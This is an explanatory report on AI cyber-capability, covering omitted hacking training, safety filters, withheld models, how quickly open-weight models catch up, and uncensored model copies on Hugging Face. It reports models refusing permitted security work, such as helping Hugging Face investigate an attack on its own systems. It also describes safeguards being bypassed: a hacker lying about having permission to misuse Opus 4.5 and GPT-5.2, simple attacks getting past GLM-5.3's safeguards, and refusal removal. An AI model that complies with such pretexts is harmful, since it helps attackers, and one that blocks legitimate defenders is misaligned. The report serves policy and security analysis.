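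Some of the older tests could not have shown a reduction. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity tests of Mythos Preview, records that both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench test. By July Anthropic had also dropped the CyberGym test because the best models were scoring near the maximum.

### Claude Opus 5

The omission was more definite in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes leaving out practice at hacking, not removing what the model read about security in pretraining.

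Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the hacking skill of Opus 5 with that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the most skilled of the three. Anthropic switched off the filters for these tests, so blocked requests did not lower the scores.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: share of targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
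| Firefox browser: share of attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks in several stages: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the open-source test, Opus 5 got about 830 starting points in 228 projects and no hints about where to look. It found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but took complete control of the program less than a third as often. In the Firefox test, it started from known crashes and was again much worse than Mythos 5 at turning them into exploits. These results fit the view that finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, while exploiting it takes more specialised practice.

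But models got much better at exploiting flaws without that practice. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives them both the faulty version and the repair. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and its successor, Opus 5, produced 99, although Anthropic had avoided training either of them on hacking. A smaller model, Sonnet 5, produced none. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 5's hacking skill also comes from its general abilities and not from targeted training. Opus 5, the best of the three models at everything else, was also by far the best at hacking.

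Anthropic published no scores for a version of Opus 5 trained on hacking, so we can't tell how much leaving out that training lowered the model's scores. Mythos 5 is a different model, and its lead may have several causes. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes only part of the gap to the missing training and suspects that model size also matters.

The gap also depends on the kind of attack tested. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks, and the system card reprints its findings. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, but was less consistent than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small companies with weak security once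 they have access to the network.

These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, as real ones often do. An attacker can use such weaknesses without inventing a new exploit, so a model that is poor at writing exploits can still be good at attacking these networks. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may therefore do little to protect a small company with an old server.

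Anthropic's strongest models have since moved further ahead. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests. A model trained without hacking practice can thus remain behind the strongest models and still become more dangerous than the strongest models of last year.

### The filters on top of Opus 5

Besides cutting back the model's hacking skill, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. It trained these classifiers on examples of prohibited requests and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

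The filters let Opus 5 search source code for flaws but block it from writing exploits, carrying out penetration tests or searching compiled programs. Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers, which is plausible because attackers often don't have the source code of a company's software. But they can read open-source code as easily as defenders can.

According to Fortune (2026), some legitimate users complained that the earlier filters on Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time, were so strict that they made it less useful for programming and security. Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often. Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8 by default, so the user still gets an answer, but from a model that can rarely complete an exploit. Members of the Cyber Verification Program get a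 version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

A hosted model can therefore have both filters and training that limits its hacking skill, but a developer who publishes the weights can't count on filters. Someone who gets past the filters on Opus 5 reaches a model that writes exploits less reliably than Mythos 5 does. Anthropic can also tighten or loosen the filters after release, which it can't do with the training.

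### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It had removed data on cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement-learning environments, and said the model had kept its general programming skill. According to AsiaOne, the company wanted to avoid publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

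Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3, which was already public, with much more training after pretraining. According to a post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers, Moonshot removed the text from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. Whatever Kimi K3's base model learned about hacking in pretraining should therefore still be in the weights.

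Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor test of whether a strong model can work out information missing from its training data. It is more like Opus 5 than the *Deep Ignorance* models, because the developers of Kimi and Opus 5 mainly withheld later training in a skill whose basics the models already had.

The version without the omission solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released version solved 81.0%. The released version solved about a tenth fewer tasks:

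(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ 90.5 ≈ 10.5%

It also failed twice as often:

(100 − 81.0) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 19.0 ÷ 9.5 = 2

Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the attacker. The doubled failure rate matters to someone who gets only one chance at a target before the defenders notice, but an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software can run the model again. A second attempt helps less than it would if failures were independent, because some tasks are too hard for the model however often it tries. With independent failures, both attempts would fail only 0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 3.6% of the time, and the released version with two attempts would beat the complete version with one.

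The test may also understate the difference between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a model solves nine tasks in ten, most of the tasks are easy for it, and a somewhat less skilled version will also solve most of them. Anthropic saw a large difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 when it counted complete exploits, but no difference when it counted flaws found. A harder test might separate the two Kimi versions more clearly, but Moonshot has not published its test, so outsiders can't judge how hard the tasks are.

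Even with the omission, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is available to download, did better on this test than Kimi K3. Moonshot slowed the increase in hacking skill but did not stop it.

This is compatible with Moonshot's stated aim because the "absolute" frontier includes hosted models, and Kimi K3 was far behind those. In the July test by the British and American governments, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST adds that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. An open-weight model could close much of that gap without extending the absolute frontier. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked the stricter question of whether the model would advance what open-weight models could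 already do. That question is more relevant to misuse because an attacker can't download a hosted model or remove its monitoring.

Moonshot posted the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on schedule, TechNode reported on 5 November. In the following month, the British and American testers do not appear to have published an assessment like the one they made of Kimi K3. Anyone with enough hardware can now run public tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro and compare it with other models. But measuring the effect of the omission would also require the version that scored 90.5%, which Moonshot has not released.

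### What an "unrestricted" copy would show

Hobbyists often publish modified open-weight models under labels such as "unrestricted" or "uncensored". Usually the label means only that the model no longer refuses requests, and removing refusals adds no skill. If a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro appears under such a label, many people will probably mistake it for proof that somebody has added back the hacking skill Moonshot left out.

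A higher score on a hacking test would not prove that the missing skill had returned either, because removing a model's refusals can also raise its score. Suppose a released model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the other 80, or 75%. If someone removes the refusals, and the 20 refused tasks are no harder than the rest, the model should solve 75 of the 100. Its score would rise by 15 points with no change in skill. A score of 85 would be better evidence that the skill had returned, because removing refusals could explain only 15 of the 25 extra points.

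A fair test would therefore compare the modified copy with the original on the tasks that both attempt. The effect of refusals may be small for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, attempted exploits and attacks on networks in the government tests despite its safeguards, and if K3.1 Pro behaves the same way, there are few refusals to remove.

Restoring the skill itself would require training on hacking tasks, and nobody has published what that would cost for a model of this size. The weights alone are too large for an ordinary computer to handle the job. But the training material may be easier to get than in biology, because software can automatically check whether an exploit worked, while checking a prediction about a virus may require a laboratory.

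Hacking skill could also grow without anyone intending it. Companies that download Kimi K3.1 Pro will train it further to make it better at programming. Hacking skill improved greatly from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as general capability increased, and the same may happen with a customised Kimi.

### Whether the cuts are worth making

The best argument for such cuts is that they take little from a model's other skills and remain when its filters fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic tasks for programming agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot has not published the complete version's score, so the cut may have lowered the result, but evidently not by much. Anyone who casually misuses the model without modifying it has only its reduced hacking skill to use. The cut should matter most for tasks near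 the limit of the model's ability, which include attacks that few people could carry out without help.

Critics suspect that the announcements are mostly marketing. Kyle O'Brien, the *Deep Ignorance* researcher who had come to doubt filtering as a complete solution, suggested this about Moonshot. The company stands to gain from looking responsible, and it still had plenty of skill to advertise. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists software security among the things the model excels at. Anthropic also has commercial and political reasons to leave out hacking practice. It can offer a model without that practice to everyone and keep a stronger one for approved customers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the missing training would hopefully mean that the US government "won't shut it down".

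The numbers that the companies published are evidence against the idea that this is only publicity. Moonshot could have announced the removal without revealing that it lowered the score by less than ten points. Maier calls the passage unusually frank for a launch post that otherwise mostly lists improved scores. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Outsiders can't know the companies' motives, but these figures show them that the protection is modest. Customers and governments may overestimate it if they remember only the announcement.

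Reducing a model's hacking skill also makes it less useful to defenders. A security team often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, persuade a manager to prioritise it, and check that the repair holds. Penetration testers need exploits every day. Anthropic can lift a filter for a hospital's security staff once it has checked who they are, but this doesn't make up for training that Opus 5 never received, so the staff would need access to a stronger model. Small organisations that run Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines get the same reduced skill as everyone else and have no approval process for requesting more.

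Defenders lose less from this because most of them mainly want to find and repair flaws in their own code, and Opus 5 does that nearly as well as Mythos 5. If leaving out hacking practice reliably weakens a model's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them, it helps defenders relative to attackers. So far the evidence is one company's comparison of models that also differ in other ways, and Opus 5's improvement at writing exploits suggests that the advantage may not last.

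### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, about a week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI hacking technology. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software or altering its code so that security programs are less likely to recognise it. The draft would restrict, but not ban, exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The stated reason for the controls is the risk that others could use such technology to get past security protections or attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The government was still taking public comments when Moonshot announced its model.

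The difference in treatment makes sense because legitimate users have little need for a product that disguises malicious software, while software companies want to find flaws before criminals do.

It is harder to decide whether a general model counts as a flaw-finding tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, finds flaws well but wasn't built solely for that purpose. If the final rules cover only specialised products, exporters could comply while publishing a general model that does the same work. If the rules cover general models, officials will need a way to decide how much hacking skill is too much. American officials in the 1990s could count the bits in an encryption key, but a hacking score depends on the test, the number of attempts and the software around the model. Developers can also choose a test on which their own model looks safe.

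Open weights would also be awkward to license country by country, because both foreign and domestic users can download them from a public page. A Chinese developer whose model fell under the rules might have to weaken it for everyone, including Chinese defenders, or stop publishing the weights. Moonshot attributed its omission to the risk of extending the frontier, and AsiaOne does not report that the draft rules influenced it. Still, a company that expects such rules has a good reason to learn how to remove hacking skill before the government requires it.

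## Tools and models withheld from the public

Moonshot published a weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro and withheld the version that solved 90.5% of its hacking tasks. Outsiders can freely modify the published model, but they don't have the withheld one and would have to build its abilities themselves.

When a maker withholds a whole product, the threat is therefore that others will re-create it. The low prices in earlier sections, such as $200 for removing a large model's refusals, apply only when someone else has paid to develop the original and released it. Anyone re-creating a product must pay for development too, and only a few companies and governments can afford that for a leading language model. But those few may be building the same thing anyway, and the maker has little influence over their progress. Announcing the product may even speed them up by showing that it can be built.

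The head start, meaning the time before others get the withheld capability, measures how long withholding worked. It helps little if nobody uses the time to prepare, and theft can cut it short, as happened with the NSA's attack tools.

### GPT-2 and face search

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with less than a tenth as many. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, and studied the effects between releases.

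On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. They followed OpenAI's description of its method, collected a similar set of web pages, and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI's head start was 189 days, or about six months. OpenAI released its own full model 75 days after theirs.

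OpenAI and its outside partners used the delay to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version about half its size. That smaller version was already public, so the final release added little. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Withholding the model may have prevented some misuse, but GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous, since anyone could have downloaded Gokaslan and Cohen's model during the last 75 days of the delay.

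In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built technology for identifying people from photographs but had withheld it because people might misuse it. Clearview AI, a small New York company, began building such a service about six years later. In January 2020 The New York Times reported that Clearview had copied more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites, and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. Clearview sold mainly to the police, but by then a Polish website, PimEyes, offered face search to anyone.

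Hardly anyone used those years to prepare. Campaigners later used an Illinois privacy law to stop Clearview from selling its database to most private companies, but that law dates from 2008, before Google's decision. People can't replace their faces the way a company can repair a program, so lawmakers would have had to do most of the preparation.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was good at hacking, and withheld it from the public. It also launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software, giving engineers a head start on repairing them.

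Anthropic was worried mainly about exploits. A single flaw often gives an attacker only a limited power, such as overwriting a small piece of memory. Security researchers call such a power an exploit primitive, and an attacker may need several to take over a computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into primitives and combine those primitives into a complete attack. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the model's release.

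A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so outside evidence is important. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar but narrower result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was already public, 40.7%. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress through 16 milestones per flaw, so a model can score well above zero without completing an exploit. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. The model Anthropic withheld therefore had a real lead, but mostly in developing exploits.

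By late May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, these flaws included a 27-year-old one in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and 271 others in an early build of the Firefox browser.

These are counts of flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a repair and users install it. Suppose a rival model can find 1,000 flaws in the software a hospital runs. The partners have already found 600 of them, the software's makers have repaired 400, and the hospital has installed 300 of the repairs. The hospital is still exposed to 700 flaws. The 100 repairs it has not installed may even have increased its risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity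 Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after the announcement.

### One model sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but filters send high-risk security questions to a safer model. Anthropic had already tried such filters on weaker models, starting with Opus 4.7.

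The split limited access to the capabilities instead of withholding them, so someone who gets past the filters on Fable 5 can use everything the approved customers have. SecureWorld reports that three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable both products for every user in the world, citing a reported way around the filters and concerns about foreign access to models with such capabilities. Anthropic complied within hours but publicly disputed the order.

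The shutdown was temporary. In August the journalists Baptista and Chen described Mythos as available to vetted organisations.

### How the British government measured the lag

An open-weight model of similar skill would end the head start for good. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that such models usually take four to seven months to catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute tests an open-weight model, finds a closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between the two releases.

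The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen need only a general technical background, while eight would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months earlier.

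The gap was wider on long tasks. An attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far, on average over ten runs, as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

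AISI considers the long tasks weaker evidence because it has only a few test networks. It also can't always tell whether a stuck model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is unable to keep a long plan going. The networks have no active defenders, so reaching a given step would be harder in a real company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

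CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But across five subject areas, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Open-weight models may be catching up faster in hacking than in other areas, though the two institutes use different tests.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A single attempt to attack a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus.

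If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November. AISI warned against assuming this because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had ever measured, and open-weight models might take longer to repeat them.

The next test suggested they had not yet done so. The July evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models averaged 20. However, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models.

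### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI made the new model by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of practice environments, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Moonshot and Anthropic had been trying to leave this kind of practice out of training.

The model also became much better at exploiting flaws, apparently by more than Z.AI had intended. Its ExploitBench score rose from GLM-5.2's 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.AI published these comparisons with the restricted Mythos 5:

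| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards working exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

CyberGym had become too easy to distinguish GLM-5.3 from Mythos 5, but the timed tests show a larger difference. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more. This widening gap fits AISI's finding that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks.

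Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks while selected security partners tried the model and the company worked on its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying a release.

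Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws but not to install the repairs on millions of computers. The work on safeguards also had limited value. Z.AI had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published a comparison with its own models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

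The safeguard figures come from a competitor, but the result is plausible. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. The comparison matters mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 unmodified, since a skilled attacker can remove its safeguards.

Other testers have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 is a large step up from its predecessor, though still behind the best models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its skill at developing exploits had more than doubled, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result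 Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

### Calculating the head start

The calculation starts on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 129 days later. If it published the weights exactly two weeks after that, on 28 August, the head start was

129 + 14 = 143 days, or about 4.7 months.

That is within AISI's range of four to seven months, near the lower end. It is also shorter than GPT-2's head start, even though two recent graduates could re-create GPT-2 and only a well-funded company could build GLM-5.3. Cost alone evidently doesn't keep a withheld model unmatched for long if several well-funded companies are trying to build an equivalent.

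The 143-day figure is based on GLM-5.3 being comparable to Mythos Preview. Z.AI reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. But CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Z.AI did, so GLM-5.3 might get only about 51% in CAISI's version of the test. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably a little behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, and the head start in that skill may have lasted slightly longer than 143 days. The head start in finding flaws may have been much shorter, since SecureWorld had already said in a headline that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at this. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 70 days after the announcement.

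Complete withholding lasted an even shorter time. Fable 5 went on sale after 63 days, with Anthropic's filters restricting the public's access to the skill. For the remaining 80 days, protection depended on how well those filters worked and on no open-weight model having caught up. Both would also have helped in April if Anthropic had released a filtered model straight away. Withholding added about two months in which Anthropic could improve the filters and outsiders could not look for ways around them.

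By August, Anthropic also had a newer restricted model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's tests, so approved defenders still had a better tool than anyone could download. A company that keeps improving its restricted model can give defenders a new head start with each version, but only on the flaws that the previous version could not find or exploit.

### Whether months are worth having

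Some security writers think this kind of restriction has become pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a careless hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security, and in more than 1,000 sessions the models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. Uren thinks such a hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine, and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle".

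In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also worries more about the free model. He argues that most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, such as writing exploits, and that a model they run privately could help them with many tasks at once. Others doubt that Mythos was so special. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and that Aisle, a security company, claimed its own system did better in several tests.

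These are good arguments against expecting too much from withholding a model. A company with reused passwords and outdated software was at risk before Mythos Preview existed, and withholding the model did nothing to protect it. But they don't show that withholding was useless against attacks on well-maintained software, where exploit-building matters most. When Uren wrote in late June, the best open-weight model scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Two months later, GLM-5.3 had nearly closed that gap. Uren was right that open-weight models would catch up quickly, but defenders had those two months to repair flaws that an attacker with an open-weight model would have struggled to exploit.

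Uren wants governments to concentrate on improving cybersecurity, which he calls a heavy lift. That work takes time, and a head start provides some. AISI likewise describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders can get enough done in a few months to justify the restrictions. Finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about seven weeks is a promising start. Settling the question would require counting how many of those flaws were still unpatched on ordinary computers when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and how many of them GLM-5.3 could exploit.

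Such a count should also include the harm to defenders whom Anthropic did not select. A small software project outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check its code in April. Z.AI used this lack of access to promote its release, writing that the world "must also have an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It says its models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

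*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure to complete a single exploit as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model in July, but GLM-5.3 has since scored 22 percentage points higher on the same test. Irregular's results are better evidence against overstating the danger from GLM-5.3 itself, since it never completed ten of the 13 attacks.

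Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations, and a free model that can do much of the same work threatens both businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain if governments decided that powerful open-weight models were too dangerous. Three days after GLM-5.3's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

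Z.AI has the opposite interests, since it gains from high scores and from the idea that open release helps defenders. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of a government that wants American companies to lead. Its tests support parts of both accounts. Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits, and Z.AI published the strongest open-weight hacking model less than five months later.

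## How restored versions spread, and what has limited them

After Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, anyone could download them, but most people could not run or modify a model of that size, so they depended on someone else to do the work and share the result. Removing refusals takes so few resources that making the first modified copy is hardly an obstacle. The spread of modified versions depends more on whether other people can find a copy, run it and trust it.

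### Thousands of modified language models

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer news site). Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so it's unclear whether the policy prohibits most of these models.

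Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face removed a modified Chinese model whose uploader had explicitly advertised it for offensive hacking. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and left others. The same uploader still offers similar models, including an "unrestricted" version of Moonshot's latest one, though the label doesn't mean that the model has regained the hacking skill it was missing. Other uploaders advertise models for attacks, and the makers of one say they have tested it by generating working ransomware.

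Hugging Face can remove uploads and suspend accounts (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*). But the company acted on modified models only when users reported them, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), and people who want such a model have no reason to report it.

Critics think the site makes misuse too easy. Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone was another matter. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called the models "certainly problematic". The developer of a program for removing refusals replied that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make this kind of removal possible, said he felt torn.

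American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems that summer, so the company resorted to a Chinese model (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Defenders of models with their refusals removed can cite this episode, but it is a better argument for publishing weights, because the article does not describe the Chinese model as modified.

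Most of the restored models uploaded to Hugging Face are copies of somebody else's work. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the company 10a Labs examined uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. They found 3,471 originals, in which somebody had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper machines. More than 1,000 accounts had published originals, but three accounts had made 52% of the copies.

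Hugging Face could therefore disrupt much of the supply by acting against a few accounts, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the site, but Garcia and colleagues say that copies of its models survive elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they had identified on at least one of five other sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai banned deepfake variants of image generators, users re-uploaded them to Hugging Face.

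The number of modified models available seems to matter less than how easily people can install them. After an automated removal program appeared in late 2025, the output of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But developers had started building more applications on modified models several months earlier. They published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Garcia and colleagues link this growth to a service that made the models much simpler to install.

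### What the labels measure

The total depends heavily on the counting method. Transformer searched for three labels and counted 6,500 uploads. Garcia and colleagues used many more search terms and found 12,360 uploads connected with removing safeguards, almost twice as many. If Transformer's 6,500 contain a similar mix of originals and copies, they represent fewer than 2,000 separate modifications.

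Download figures can be even more misleading. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 "uncensored" models in mid-2025, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular account for about 85 million. Most of those ten are ordinary releases from well-known developers, which the researchers included because they lacked adequate safeguards to begin with. Downloads of these releases therefore don't show that people were looking for modified models.

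Models labelled uncensored also don't always comply. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they had classified as uncensored, and the models answered 69% of them without a recognisable refusal. A smaller group of models with safeguards answered 23%. Many of the uncensored models still refused fairly often.

Uploaders' descriptions give some idea of what the models are for. About 30% mention erotic role-play, and 3.6% mention offensive security. On three criminal forums, Lin and colleagues found only 32 listings that involved these models. The last two figures could understate criminal interest, because a hacker can use a general-purpose model and has little reason to say so.

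Estimates of how many applications are malicious also differ widely. Garcia and colleagues classified 25% of 1,643 public applications as malicious, using a language model whose judgements they did not check against human ones. Lin and colleagues had two security specialists review each application and found that 14 out of 229, or 6%, were malicious, but their sample was smaller and older. The share may have risen between the two samples, or the teams may have defined "malicious" differently.

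None of these figures measures the number of victims. To link modified models to harm, investigators would have to find them in real attacks, as Litvak did with published hacking tools by searching malware for their code. This would be harder with a language model, because an attacker can use it to write a program that contains no part of the model.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Companies and police have had more success against copies of Cobalt Strike, the commercial attack-testing program. Its maker vets buyers, but criminals got around this by stealing older versions and making cracked copies, which run without a valid licence, according to a Europol statement in Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*. Other criminals then downloaded these copies from illegal marketplaces.

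In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft estimates that hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

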